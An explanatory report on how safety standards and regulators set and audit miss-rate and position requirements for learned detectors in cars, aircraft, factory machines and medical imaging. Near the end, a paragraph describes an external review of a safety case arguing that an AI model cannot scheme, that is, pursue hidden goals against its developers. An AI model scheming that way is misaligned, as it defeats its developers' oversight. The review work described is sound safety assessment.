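Abbaspour and colleagues, who work at the chipmaker Qualcomm, also give an example of a hazard that ISO 26262 alone would underrate. A car offers hands-off driving only on suitable roads, but its perception software wrongly classifies the road as suitable, and the driver lets go of the wheel. ISO 26262 ratings depend on a hazard's severity, how often the situation arises and how easily people can control it. The engineers rated possible injuries as severe but probably survivable, and the situation as normally controllable. With those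 ratings, a hazard that rarely arises needs only ordinary quality management and no special safety requirements.

ISO 21448 requires developers to assess the remaining risk from the same hazard, however rarely the situation arises. A detector that received the lowest rating under ISO 26262 therefore still needs this analysis. In their example, Abbaspour and colleagues assume that the risk exceeds the acceptance criterion, without calculating either. They then require diverse sensing to confirm that the car is on a suitable road, but don't specify how reliable the sensing has to be.

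Clause C.6.3.2 of ISO 21448 contains an example of a statistical argument. Patel and Jung point out that it assumes a single environment and does not state what holds in other environments. For example, a developer who followed it for clear weather would still have no argument for rain.

### What happens when a requirement holds only in some conditions

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can publish faster than a full standard. Developers must identify cases where an AI component meets its safety requirements for only some of the possible inputs, and report them to the team responsible for the larger system that contains the component.

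Reporting matters because a detector's supplier often can't fix a problem alone. Suppose a detector meets its limit on wrong detections in clear weather but exceeds it in rain. Patel and Jung divide the remedies between two companies. The supplier can set a stricter uncertainty threshold for rain, but the car then has to recognise rain, and mistakes in recognising it use up part of the permitted risk. The supplier can also use one threshold strict enough for both conditions, but this rejects more correct detections in clear weather.

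The vehicle manufacturer can also exclude rain from the operational design domain (ODD), restrict what the car does in rain, or add a safeguard in the tracking or planning software. Only the manufacturer can decide whether a looser limit is acceptable, because accepting one means permitting less risk from another component.

Patel and Jung advise treating a condition with too little data as unverified. This is a sensible reading of the reporting duty, because a developer who reported only proven failures could avoid reporting anything by collecting very little data in the rain.

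ISO/PAS 8800 also gives nearly identical neighbouring frames, one in the training data and the next in the test data, as an example of a lack of independence. High recall measured on such a split would therefore be poor evidence under the specification.

### Testing the whole car: FMVSS 127

The US emergency-braking standard, FMVSS 127, applies to cars and other vehicles of up to 4,536 kg. To pass its pedestrian tests, a vehicle must give a warning, brake by itself and avoid touching a mannequin when the driver does not brake. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, the online text of the regulation, sets out the tests.

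| Mannequin | Car's speed | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Adult crossing from the right at 5 km/h, in line with the middle of the car | 10–60 km/h | Daylight and darkness |
| Adult crossing from the right at 5 km/h, a quarter of the way across the car's front | 10–60 km/h | Daylight |
| Adult crossing from the left at 8 km/h | 10–60 km/h | Daylight |
| Child crossing at 5 km/h from behind two parked cars | 10–50 km/h | Daylight |
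| Adult standing in the car's path | 10–55 km/h | Daylight and darkness |
| Adult walking away from the car at 5 km/h | 10–65 km/h | Daylight and darkness |

Daylight means at least 2,000 lux, and darkness means at most 0.2 lux, not counting the car's own headlamps. Testers run the dark tests once with low beams and once with high beams. The dark tests matter because 77% of US pedestrian deaths occur in darkness, according to NHTSA's explanation of the rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024).

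Two tests cover false alarms, both in daylight at 80 km/h. The car drives over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks in one test, and between two parked cars in the other. It fails if it brakes at least 0.25 g (2.5 m/s²) harder than the driver does, so it can brake gently and unnecessarily and still pass.

The tests take place on a dry road, with clean sensors and no rain, fog or smoke. To cover some of what the tests leave out, eCFR also requires the car to detect malfunctions, including a loss of performance caused by a blocked sensor, and to warn the driver when it can no longer meet the standard. This resembles the reporting duty in ISO/PAS 8800, except that the car reports to its driver during use.

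As of December 2026, most manufacturers have to comply with the automatic emergency braking mandate from 1 September 2029. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, a press release of 24 November 2026, announces a proposal to move that date to 1 September 2031. Small manufacturers would have until 2032 instead of 2030. The proposal is still open for comment.

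The dispute is partly about what detectors can do. In 2024, NHTSA argued that the requirements were practicable, citing a 2023 Toyota Corolla Hybrid that avoided every collision with stopped and slower cars ahead. In a harder test, with the car ahead braking sharply at 80 km/h, the Corolla made contact in three of five runs, at about 5 km/h or less. By November 2026, NHTSA's preliminary results showed that 2025 models had difficulty avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. NHTSA concluded that the technology had progressed less than expected.

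Carmakers had opposed the rule from the start. The Federal Register's November 2024 notice, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, corrected an error in the test with the hidden child but denied most of their requests. Their trade association then went to court. In April 2026, Harris, Cheatum and Brown reported in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that the case was still on hold.

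Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes a safety campaign group that calls the delay unnecessary. The group finds it hard to reconcile the delay with the government's efforts to speed up the introduction of automated vehicles, which also depend on automatic braking.

### Working backwards from a test speed

FMVSS 127 contains no detection distance, but the speeds imply one. Take the adult crossing in front of a car at 60 km/h, or 16.7 m/s. Assume that the car brakes at 7 m/s² and that half a second passes between the first usable detection and full braking:

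- Distance covered in half a second: 16.7 × 0.5 = 8.3 m
- Braking distance: 16.7² ÷ (2 × 7) = 19.8 m
- Distance at which the car must detect the mannequin: 28 m

The same assumptions give required detection distances of 24 metres for the standing adult at 55 km/h and 21 metres for the child at 50 km/h. A car that braked at 9 m/s², which may be possible on the dry test track, would need to detect the crossing adult at 24 metres instead of 28.

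The pass criterion affects the required detection distance as much as the braking does. Carmakers asked NHTSA to require complete avoidance only at lower speeds and to allow reduced-speed impacts at higher ones. They pointed to UN Regulation 152, the emergency-braking rule used in Europe and elsewhere. According to their comments in NHTSA's document, it requires no contact with another car up to 40 km/h and permits limited impact speeds from 42 to 60 km/h. If a rule accepted a worse outcome for the pedestrian, allowing a car travelling at 60 km/h to hit them at 30 km/h, the required detection distance would fall from 28 to 23 metres.

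NHTSA refused because only about 1% of deaths in rear-end crashes occur where the speed limit is 40 km/h or less. For the tests with a car ahead, it based the speeds on crash data, what existing systems could do, and how fast its staff could safely run the tests. Passing at the top speed therefore doesn't mean that a car is safe at every speed where people die.

### How many misses would the test reveal?

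Each pedestrian test effectively begins when the car is four seconds from the mannequin, which at 60 km/h is 67 metres. A car that needs to detect the adult mannequin by 28 metres reaches that distance 2.3 seconds later. At 30 frames a second, its detector could miss the mannequin in all of the first 69 frames and the car would still pass, although it would fail the crossing study's requirement to find everyone at 50 metres.

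The hidden-child test is much stricter. The two parked cars stand in a line at least 2.2 metres from the centre of the test car's path, and the child crosses one metre beyond the front of the farther one. If the camera is two metres behind the front bumper, it has a clear view of half the child's body when the child is about 2.3 metres from the centre of the path. The child takes 1.65 seconds to walk that far, and in that time a car at 50 km/h covers 23 metres. Since the car must detect the child at 21 metres, it has about 0.16 seconds, or five frames, to spare. If it braked at 9 m/s², it would have about 11 frames to spare.

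A detector can therefore miss 69 frames in a row and still pass one test, but only five in another, although the rule sets no miss rate. A developer could turn the second figure into a requirement that the detector miss a child for no more than five frames in a row once half of the child's body is visible. This limit follows from a speed, a layout and a braking rate that anyone can check, unlike the crossing study's limit of one miss in five frames.

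### What the test leaves open about boxes

The adult mannequin crossing the road is still 2.3 metres from the centre of the car's path when the car has to detect it. If the car is 1.8 metres wide, the mannequin is about 1.4 metres outside the path. The software therefore has to predict where the mannequin is going, or brake for anyone who is close, before the mannequin is in front of the car.

Prediction requires very accurate positions. Suppose the software estimates walking speed from two positions measured half a second apart, and each is off by 50 cm, in opposite directions. The estimate would then be off by 2 m/s, more than the mannequin's actual speed of 1.4 m/s. Averaging over more frames would reduce the error, but 50 cm on its own is a loose limit for prediction.

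A car that brakes for everyone near its path could pass FMVSS 127, because none of the standard's false-alarm tests includes a pedestrian who stays on the pavement. For example, a detector could draw pedestrian boxes three times too wide, and the car could brake for people waiting at bus stops, without failing any of the tests.

For boxes around cars, the standard does limit enlargement, though unintentionally. The two parked cars in the false-alarm test are 4.5 metres apart, which leaves 1.35 metres on each side of a test car 1.8 metres wide. If the parked cars are also 1.8 metres wide and the software enlarges their boxes by a factor of more than 2.5, the boxes reach into the test car's path. The test car would therefore brake with the factor of 3 that Schuster and colleagues proved for a minimum IoU of 0.5, but would just get through with their factor of 2.33 for a minimum IoU of 0.6.

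### The case for and against vehicle tests

The strongest reason to test the whole car is that the same test works for any design, whether the manufacturer uses cameras, radar, laser scanners or a single network that steers directly from images. Nobody has to argue that a recall of 93% is enough, or assume that misses are independent, because the result includes every error in the chain and how the errors combine.

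Testing also keeps the regulator independent. US law requires vehicle safety standards to be practicable and stated in objective terms. NHTSA aims to buy its test cars on the open market without telling the manufacturer, so that it tests the same cars customers buy. It rejected simulation as a compliance test partly because the agency would need access to the manufacturer's confidential software. It also had no assurance yet that simulated scenarios would represent the real world, or that the results would match those of an actual car.

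NHTSA may test at any speed in the range, so a manufacturer can't tune a car to a few known speeds. The agency turned down Honda's suggestion to test only the worst cases because it had found that two cars avoided a stopped vehicle more reliably at 48 km/h than at 40. A learned or heavily tuned system doesn't always perform better at lower speeds, even though a slower approach ought to be easier.

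The main weakness is the small number of runs. The pedestrian tests have 12 combinations of movement and lighting. If a car completes one run of each without a collision, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its collision rate is below 22%, and even that assumes the runs are independent samples of the same situation. A car that hit one in every hundred pedestrians it had to brake for would be a serious danger on the road, but it would pass these tests nearly nine times out of ten.

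The test conditions are also narrow. The regulation specifies the mannequins in detail to make results repeatable, so developers know exactly what their detector will have to recognise. SMIRK's safety cage rejected a construction worker far more often than the other pedestrians, and a test with one standard adult and one standard child would probably not have revealed that. The woman who died in Tempe was pushing a bicycle in the dark, in front of a car travelling at 72 km/h. FMVSS 127 requires emergency braking for pedestrians to work at speeds of up to 73 km/h, but the crossing tests go only up to 60 km/h and include no one with a bicycle.

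False alarms are the least settled part. Bosch, Ford, Honda and others told NHTSA that a ban on contact at high speeds would cause more unnecessary braking. The agency replied that better sensors and more development time would solve the problem. The two false-alarm scenarios can't show which side is right. In its 2026 proposal, NHTSA asked for data on false braking and its risks.

### Auditing the safety case instead

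A short list of track tests would cover too little for driverless vehicles, because they have to handle everything on their route, whereas an emergency brake acts only when a collision is close. The global regulation that the UN forum adopted in June 2026 therefore uses a safety-case approach. Under the EU's Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, the manufacturer submits a description of the driving system and its safety concept. The approval authority, or a technical service working for it, assesses them, audits the manufacturer's safety management and tests the vehicle's behaviour.

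An auditor can ask questions that a track test leaves open, such as why the detector is allowed to miss five frames but not ten, how the developers know that the limit also holds in rain, and whether the test recordings are independent. ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 (a standard for the safety cases of autonomous products) give auditors and manufacturers a shared vocabulary for these questions, but the manufacturer still has to supply the numbers and defend them.

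The drawback of an audit is that the authority depends on evidence from the company it regulates. An audit needs access to data and software, and people who can spot errors in a derivation, whereas a track test needs only a car and a mannequin. Even the crossing study's reviewers apparently missed that its 50-metre braking distance should have been 25 metres.

The United States may continue to rely more on testing. NHTSA plans to ask for public comment on how to assess automated driving systems, and expects to identify driving skills that it can check with objective, practicable and repeatable tests. Such tests would also be useful to an auditor. A few runs with the hidden mannequin at 50 km/h could not prove a safety case's claim that the detector never loses a visible child for more than five frames, but one collision would be enough reason to re-examine the argument.

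## What do regulators of aircraft, machines and medical imaging ask to see?

Outside road transport, regulators also let developers set most of a detector's numerical requirements, but they fix different parts of the calculation. Aviation authorities set the acceptable probability of a failure. Machine-safety standards define reliability levels for safety functions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examines the rule for deciding whether a mark on a medical image counts as a hit.

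### Aircraft: a failure rate or a careful process?

Aviation has traditionally set a maximum failure probability for hardware but not for software. Software developers instead follow a process that becomes stricter as the possible effects of an error become more severe. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* notes that the software guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities and concentrate on finding and correcting development errors.

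A learned detector doesn't fit this division. It runs as software, but it will give wrong answers for some share of its inputs however carefully its developers work. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore asks for evidence about both the development process and the detector's performance.

Werner (2025), in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations*, describes EASA's "learning assurance" as the agency's counterpart to the assurance process for traditional software. Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft* reported that the idea came from a joint study by EASA and the Swiss start-up Daedalean. Developers define how people will use the system, the conditions in which it operates, and a separate operational design domain (ODD) for the learned component. The ODD is separate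 because the component may not work in all the conditions in which the system operates. If an aircraft may taxi in fog but its sign detector works only in clear air, the aircraft needs another way to detect signs in fog.

In a September 2026 paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) lists questions that an authority could put to a developer:

- What decision or action may the system influence, and what should nobody use it for?
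- Does the test evidence cover normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions?
- How did the developers select and label the data, and are the data representative?
- How does the evidence connect to the safety assessment?

A detection requirement has to answer the last question, but according to Pai's paper, the EASA guidance available in 2025 did not explain how to derive a model's requirements from a safety objective, which metrics to use, or what values would be acceptable. A developer therefore has to derive the requirements, as Pai attempted for taxiway signs, and the authority has to judge the derivation without a standard method to compare it with.

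EASA also asks whether the human role is realistic, and warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough. The answer can change the numerical limit. If pilots came to rely on the taxiway-sign alert and its grade rose from minor to "major", the limit would fall from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵ per flight hour.

The amount of evidence should match the risk and how much people rely on the system. EASA applies this principle to the AI tools that companies use in their own work. A tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. By that reasoning, a developer could use a model to label a test set if people checked every box. The checking would have to be good, however. In the experiment by Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, reviewers raised the average overlap of a detector's boxes by only one or two percentage points.

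### The aviation rules are still drafts

EASA has published its approach as guidance in concept papers and has begun to turn it into rules. The guidance depends on how much the system does by itself. A Level 1 system assists a person, a Level 2 system cooperates with a person and can act under human oversight, and a Level 3 system operates with little or no human intervention. A system that only gives an alert about a taxiway sign would probably be Level 1, and one that also brakes the aircraft would probably be Level 2.

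EASA's first draft rules are a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07. EASA presents them as aviation's response to the EU's AI Act and expects them to maintain the current level of safety. They are general, and a second notice will apply them to particular parts of aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (AIN, 2025) gave 2026 as the date for the second notice. In September 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that EASA had not yet responded to the comments on the first.

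Industry is writing a matching standard, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The joint committee dates from 2019 and includes companies, authorities and universities. The standard's publication date has slipped repeatedly. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), the two standards bodies behind it, were aiming for June 2026. By April 2026, EUROCAE (2026) was aiming for the third quarter. EUROCAE's committee page, *WG-114*, now lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

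| Document | Content | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Guidance for Levels 1 and 2 | Published March 2024 |
| EASA concept paper, proposed Issue 3 | Adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Published 3 June 2026; comments closed 12 August |
| NPA 2025-07 | General specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics | Published 10 November 2025; comments closed March 2026 |
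| Second notice | Application to individual areas of aviation | Still to come in September 2026 |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Process standard for systems that use machine learning | Draft, due 31 December 2026 |

The committee wants regulators to recognise ED-324 as an acceptable means of compliance, a method that an authority accepts for showing that a product meets the rules. Recognition would settle many arguments about process, but probably not what recall a detector needs, because a process standard describes the steps developers must take and each project has to supply its own numbers. Worked examples could help, but the committee's report on use cases has been delayed from mid-2026 to June 2027.

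In 2024, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a roadmap that separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. Most object detectors are in the first group, which is easier to assure because the model used in flight is the same one that was tested. Even so, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026), a US research report, finds continuing uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

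### How accurately must a detector place a runway?

Daedalean's study with EASA proposed an assurance framework, using a camera-based landing system as its example, but did not produce an approved product. Landing is a good test of a localisation requirement because the aircraft acts directly on the reported position. Developers also want to use machine learning for this task. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) identifies perception in poor visibility as a problem that conventional engineering cannot readily solve.

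Suppose a detector marks the four corners of the runway, and later software calculates from them how far the aircraft is to the left or right of the centreline. When the aircraft is off to one side, the near and far ends of the runway shift by different amounts in the image, so the runway appears to lean. For a camera pointing roughly along the runway:

difference in shift = focal length × sideways offset × (1 / distance to near end − 1 / distance to far end)

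This example uses the camera from the earlier sections, with a focal length of 1,370 pixels, and a runway 2,000 metres long and 45 metres wide. On a normal three-degree approach, an aircraft at a height of 60 metres is about 845 metres from the near end of the runway. At that distance, each metre of sideways offset produces a difference of 1.14 pixels.

Designers can turn this into a requirement by starting with the space on the runway. If the outer wheels are 5 metres from the aircraft's centreline, they have 17.5 metres to spare on each side. Wind, steering and the rest of the navigation system use some of that. If the designers allowed the detector a quarter of the 17.5 metres, or 4.4 metres, it could misplace the far end of the runway relative to the near end by up to 5 pixels.

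At 5 kilometres from the runway, the same 5 pixels correspond to an offset of 64 metres. The aircraft still has time to correct an error at that distance, so it doesn't need the final accuracy yet, but it does need to converge on the centreline. A sound requirement would state the permitted error in metres and reduce it as the aircraft approaches.

An overlap score would be a poor substitute. If the detector places the far end of the runway 5 pixels too far to one side and gets everything else right, it reaches the maximum allowed error, but its outline still has an IoU of about 0.90 with the true one.

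Developers of runway detectors have an advantage over developers of pedestrian detectors because they can calculate where the runway's corners should appear in each image instead of relying on an annotator. They can do this because surveyors have measured the runway and test aircraft can carry precise satellite positioning equipment. They still have to allow for errors in the camera's calibration and in the images' time stamps.

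### Industrial machines: from test objects to people

Factories usually protect workers from robots with fences, light curtains and low speeds. A light curtain is a row of parallel beams that stops the machine when something interrupts one of them. Its detection capability is the size of the smallest object it is certain to detect. A curtain with a detection capability of 14 millimetres, for example, can detect a finger, and a tester can check the capability with a rod of that diameter.

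Reliability is a separate requirement. ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety functions of machine controls, has five performance levels, a to e, each corresponding to a range of dangerous failures per hour. Level b requires fewer than 10⁻⁵ and level e fewer than 10⁻⁷.

The separation works because a working light curtain detects the rod every time. A learned detector can miss a person even when nothing has failed, and no rod can represent everyone who might walk past. Its detection capability is therefore also probabilistic, and developers have to decide how a miss rate relates to a performance level.

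Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues at the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS attempted this in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*. In their example, people and automated transport vehicles share a production hall with a robot arm. Three ceiling cameras cover the area around the arm. The arm must stop for a person but keep working when a vehicle passes.

They found no machine standard that explains how to do this. Existing standards apply the same requirements to AI as to conventional software and give little guidance on suitable models, metrics or safeguards. A dedicated specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still in development when they wrote. They therefore took their development process from the car industry's ISO/PAS 8800.

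They derived the requirement that a forceful collision between the arm and a person must be improbable from a risk assessment under ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety. They divided this requirement into smaller goals, one of which was that the detector must have a "sufficiently low" miss rate within the ODD. They defined "sufficiently low" as performance level b.

The white paper does not give the ratings that led to level b. In ISO 13849-1, that level is for hazards that cause only slight, normally reversible injuries. A hazard that can cause serious injury needs at least level c, and often d or e. A safety case for level b would have to show that the arm is too slow or too light to injure anyone seriously.

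### Do nine frames make the detector safe?

The detector missed 1,897 of 7,532 labelled people in the test images, a miss rate of about 25%. Kurzidem and colleagues had deliberately included difficult cases, such as people who were partly hidden or fully covered by their clothing, so the rate in an ordinary factory could be much lower. They propose to combine successive frames, and calculate how many they need:

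0.2518ⁿ < 10⁻⁵, which gives n ≥ 9

If the arm stops whenever the detector finds a person in at least one of nine frames, the system fails only when the detector misses the person in all nine. If the misses are independent, the probability of that is about 4 in a million.

This compares two different quantities. The left side is the probability of missing a person during one set of nine frames, and the right side is a number of failures per hour. To connect them, the developers need to know how often people approach the arm. With two approaches an hour, the expected number of failures is 8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, just inside the limit. With three it is 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, and level b is out of reach. A busy hall with 20 approaches an hour would exceed the limit eight times over. (This counts every missed approach as dangerous, although the arm may sometimes be out of reach.)

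If the misses were independent, the developers could correct that by using 11 frames instead of nine. By the same formula, this would reach level d, which is ten times stricter than level b. That should make a reviewer suspicious, as it should in the aircraft example.

Kurzidem and colleagues state that their calculation holds only if the misses are independent and the detector has no systematic weaknesses. They also show that the detector has such weaknesses, since it had trouble with a person bending down to tie a shoe and with another whose body was mostly hidden behind a box. Someone tying a shoe may stay bent down for five seconds, and at ten frames a second the detector can fail for the same reason in 50 frames.

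Waiting for more frames also takes time. At the white paper's assumed maximum walking speed of 1.6 m/s, a person can walk 1.4 metres while the system collects nine frames at ten frames a second, and the arm then needs time to stop. At 30 frames a second the distance falls to 0.48 metres, but the frames are more alike, so their errors are more likely to repeat. The rule would increase unnecessary stops as well. If each frame independently had a 1% chance of a false detection, about 9% of nine-frame sets would stop the arm.

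Using different kinds of sensor is a better solution than taking repeated readings from the same one. A box that hides a person from one ceiling camera may not hide them from the other two. Kurzidem and colleagues also added a conventional motion detector, which doesn't need to recognise a human shape. It should notice someone bending down, but it could miss a person who stands still next to the arm. Transport vehicles move too, so a system that stopped for all movement could not let them pass. The researchers left the evaluation of these safeguards to the next round of development, so they have not yet shown that the system meets even level b.

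Their process allows developers to renegotiate a safety requirement if no safeguard makes it achievable. This can be legitimate if they also change how the arm is used, for example by slowing it down so that a collision would do less harm. If they only relax the requirement until the detector passes, it will match the detector's performance but no longer protect the worker.

### What the EU Machinery Regulation changes

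Under the EU's Machinery Directive, manufacturers can assess many machines themselves. Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces the directive on 20 January 2027. Products that need an outside assessment under the regulation include safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning, and machines with such systems built in. Their manufacturers must involve a notified body, an organisation that an EU country has authorised to carry out such assessments, even if they follow all the relevant standards.

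The wording does not settle whether the category includes a detector that stops learning before the manufacturer sells it. Such a detector could be excluded because its behaviour no longer evolves, or included because its behaviour came from training instead of from a programmer, which is the reason for wanting an independent check. The Fraunhofer detector's weakness with crouching people would be equally dangerous under either reading.

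The regulation does not set a miss rate. A notified body that examined the nine-frame calculation would have to ask for the missing figures itself, starting with how serious an injury the arm can cause and how many times an hour people approach it.

### Medical imaging: when does a mark count as a hit?

When software marks possible tumours or other lesions for a doctor, testers have to decide whether a mark near a lesion, but not exactly on it, counts as finding the lesion. The FDA's guidance on computer-assisted detection, revised in 2022, recommends that developers describe their scoring rule, fix it in advance, and make sure it suits the way doctors will use the software. The rule can depend on how much the mark and the lesion overlap, whether the centre of one falls inside the other, or the judgement of expert readers.

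A regulator would care how close a mark must be to a lesion to count as a hit, because a developer who chose this limit after seeing the results could raise the measured recall without improving the software. Suppose the breast covers 15,000 square millimetres of an X-ray image and contains one lesion, and the software places two marks at random. If a mark counts as a hit when it is within 20 millimetres of the lesion's centre, the software will hit the lesion 16% of the time. With a limit of 5 millimetres, it will do so only 1% of the time.

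An overlap rule has a similar weakness. If any overlap counts as a hit, a mark that covers half the breast will hit most lesions. The crossing study needed a maximum size for its labels for much the same reason.

The right tolerance depends on how the mark is used. A radiologist who sees a mark will inspect the tissue around it, so a mark 10 millimetres from a lesion may still be useful. If software used the same coordinates to guide a biopsy needle, that error could make the needle miss. To defend a tolerance, a developer needs evidence about how radiologists respond to marks, such as how often they overlook a lesion when the mark is a certain distance away.

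The FDA's guidance also covers studies in which doctors read images with and without the software. These studies measure whether the doctors make better decisions with it, so the results depend less on the rule for scoring individual marks. Many developers bring a product to the US market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. Comparing the recall of the two devices is meaningful only if the developer scores both by the same rule on comparable images. Otherwise the new device could look better because its rule is more generous.

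A regulator can judge a detector by what its users find with it, rather than by how accurately it places boxes. GI Genius, which the FDA authorised in April 2021, draws green squares around possible growths in live colonoscopy video. The FDA based its decision on a randomised trial in Italy, with 263 patients in the main analysis. Doctors who used the software found laboratory-confirmed cancers or adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) in 55.1% of patients, compared with 42.0% for doctors without it.

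Interpreting that result doesn't require deciding how closely a green square must fit a growth, because the laboratory examined the tissue. But the size of the benefit is uncertain. If the two groups were about equal in size, a 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from roughly 1 to 25 percentage points. The doctors also took more biopsies with the software, including some from growths that turned out to be harmless.

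The trial measured a doctor and software working together, so it would provide very little evidence about a machine that removed growths by itself. Such a machine would need a limit on position error in millimetres. A car manufacturer could not easily copy the method either. A few hundred patients can reveal a difference because doctors find adenomas in about half of such patients, but collisions with pedestrians are far too rare for a trial of that size.

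### Who sets the number, and who defends it?

In all three sectors, the developer chooses and must defend the detector's miss rate and position limit. The regulators differ in how much of the argument they supply.

| | Aircraft | Industrial machines in the EU | Medical imaging in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit for the whole system | The regulator sets a failure probability for each severity | The manufacturer's risk assessment selects a performance level, and a standard defines its failure rate | No general limit; the FDA weighs benefits and risks or compares the device with an earlier one |
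| Rule for a correct detection | Proposed by the developer | Proposed by the developer | Proposed by the developer and fixed before the study |
| Outside examiner | EASA or the FAA | A notified body, for learned safety functions covered by the 2027 rules | The FDA |
| Main evidence | Safety assessment, records of the learning process, and tests across the ODD | Risk assessment, reliability calculation and tests | Tests on labelled images, and studies of doctors or patients |

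Aviation gives developers the firmest starting point because the acceptable rate for a minor failure, 10⁻³ per flight hour, is already settled. Medical regulation is more explicit about the scoring rule, and changing that rule can affect a result as much as changing the detector. Developers of runway or factory detectors could adopt that practice now by writing down, before the test, which position errors count as misses and how the aircraft or robot would respond to each.

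## How does an independent assessor test the argument?

The developers who choose a detector's limits also write the argument that justifies them, so an independent assessor has to check it. The assessor reads the safety case, examines the evidence and judges whether the conclusion follows. This can catch errors that testing the detector would never reveal, such as a braking distance given as 50 metres when it should be 25.

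### Who assesses a safety case?

The assessor may be a colleague from another department, a commercial assessment firm or a regulator. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety functions, requires more independence at higher safety integrity levels (SILs), which run from 1 to 4 and express how reliably a safety function must work. According to Intertek (2026), which sells such assessments, higher levels require a demonstrably independent organisation.

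Intertek typically gets involved at the planning stage and reviews the project again later. Starting early lets developers correct a bad requirement before they collect data to meet it. However, an assessor who advises on the argument may later have to judge their own advice, and even an outside firm has a reason to keep its client happy.

UL 4600, the safety-case standard for autonomous products, calls for an independent assessment as well as the developer's own audit. UL's *Intent and key principles* explains that the standard covers how to build a safety case and assess conformance, but sets no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk. An assessor can therefore object if a developer doesn't justify a 7% limit on missed detections, but can't look up the right limit in UL 4600.

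Certification authorities accept a safety case if it has no major flaws in its reasoning or weaknesses in its evidence, according to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a paper on using language models as reviewers. Assessors can look for such flaws in several ways.

### Tracing numbers and looking for defeaters

The simplest technique is to trace each number to its source and recalculate it. In the safety case for SMIRK, the simulated emergency brake, one results table lists 2,972 missed pedestrians within 50 metres with the safety cage on, but another uses 2,927. Subtracting the correct detections from the number of pedestrians gives 2,927, so the first figure is probably a copying error from the row for 80 metres. The discrepancy is harmless because both figures give a miss rate of 3.2%. An assessor doing the same check would also find that the limit on repeated misses changes from 1% to 3% without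 explanation, and should ask who approved the change and why.

Assurance 2.0, an approach by the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, makes the search for doubts part of writing the case. A defeater is a reason why a claim might not hold. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who apply the approach to autonomous systems in a report for the UK's defence laboratory, distinguish two kinds:

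- A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false. If a detector is supposed to place every pedestrian within 50 cm, one error of 70 cm rebuts the claim.
- An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the claim without showing that it is false. If the labels may be 30 cm off, a measured error of 40 cm no longer shows that the true error is below 50 cm.

Bloomfield and colleagues also want each step of the argument to have a side claim explaining why the lower-level claims or evidence are enough to support the higher one. For the 50 cm limit, the side claim would be that a car that locates people to within 50 cm will stop whenever it should. Without a side claim, an assessor has to guess what the developers were relying on.

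Another way to find defeaters is to write a counter-case, an argument that tries to refute the claim. Bloomfield's team also held two workshops where government staff and outside experts looked for defeaters in the team's argument templates.

Published safety cases provide few examples of defeaters. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) searched for papers from 2004 to 2024 and ended up with six safety arguments from ten papers. It sorted their defeaters into seven categories. The search often turned up partial safety cases that did not mention defeaters, so assessors will often have to list defeaters themselves.

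*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how an external team reviewed an argument that an AI model was unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals against its developers' wishes. Two reviewers each took a separate branch of the argument, checked the logic of every element and then criticised each other's work. They recorded their doubts as defeaters on the diagram of the argument. The team found flaws including an incomplete top claim, poorly defined terms and missing side claims.

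Pedestrian detection is a very different subject, but its safety arguments can have the same flaws. For example, the crossing study does not clearly define "actual position" in its 50 cm limit.

### The two inspections of SMIRK

A Fagan inspection is a formal review of a document, named after Michael Fagan, who described the method in 1976. SMIRK's developers held two, one of the system requirements and one of the data specification. Borg and colleagues describe six steps:

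1. **Planning:** The authors prepared the document and invited reviewers.
2. **Overview:** The lead authors explained the document's structure and introduced a checklist. Each reviewer received a particular perspective to inspect from, based on their expertise.
3. **Preparation:** Each reviewer read the document alone and noted questions, problems and necessary improvements.
4. **Inspection meeting:** Two weeks later, everyone met online, went through the whole document and compared findings.
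5. **Rework:** The lead authors revised the document and recorded each change in the project's public code repository.
6. **Follow-up:** The reviewers who had raised problems checked the corrections.

During the rework, the authors also used capture-recapture to estimate how much work remained. Biologists developed this method to count animals. Software engineers have used it since 1992 to estimate how many faults an inspection has missed, according to Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004), in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. In its simplest form, with two reviewers:

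total faults ≈ (faults A found × faults B found) / faults both found

If A finds 12 faults and B finds 10, with 6 in common, the estimated total is 20. Together they have found 16, so about 4 remain.

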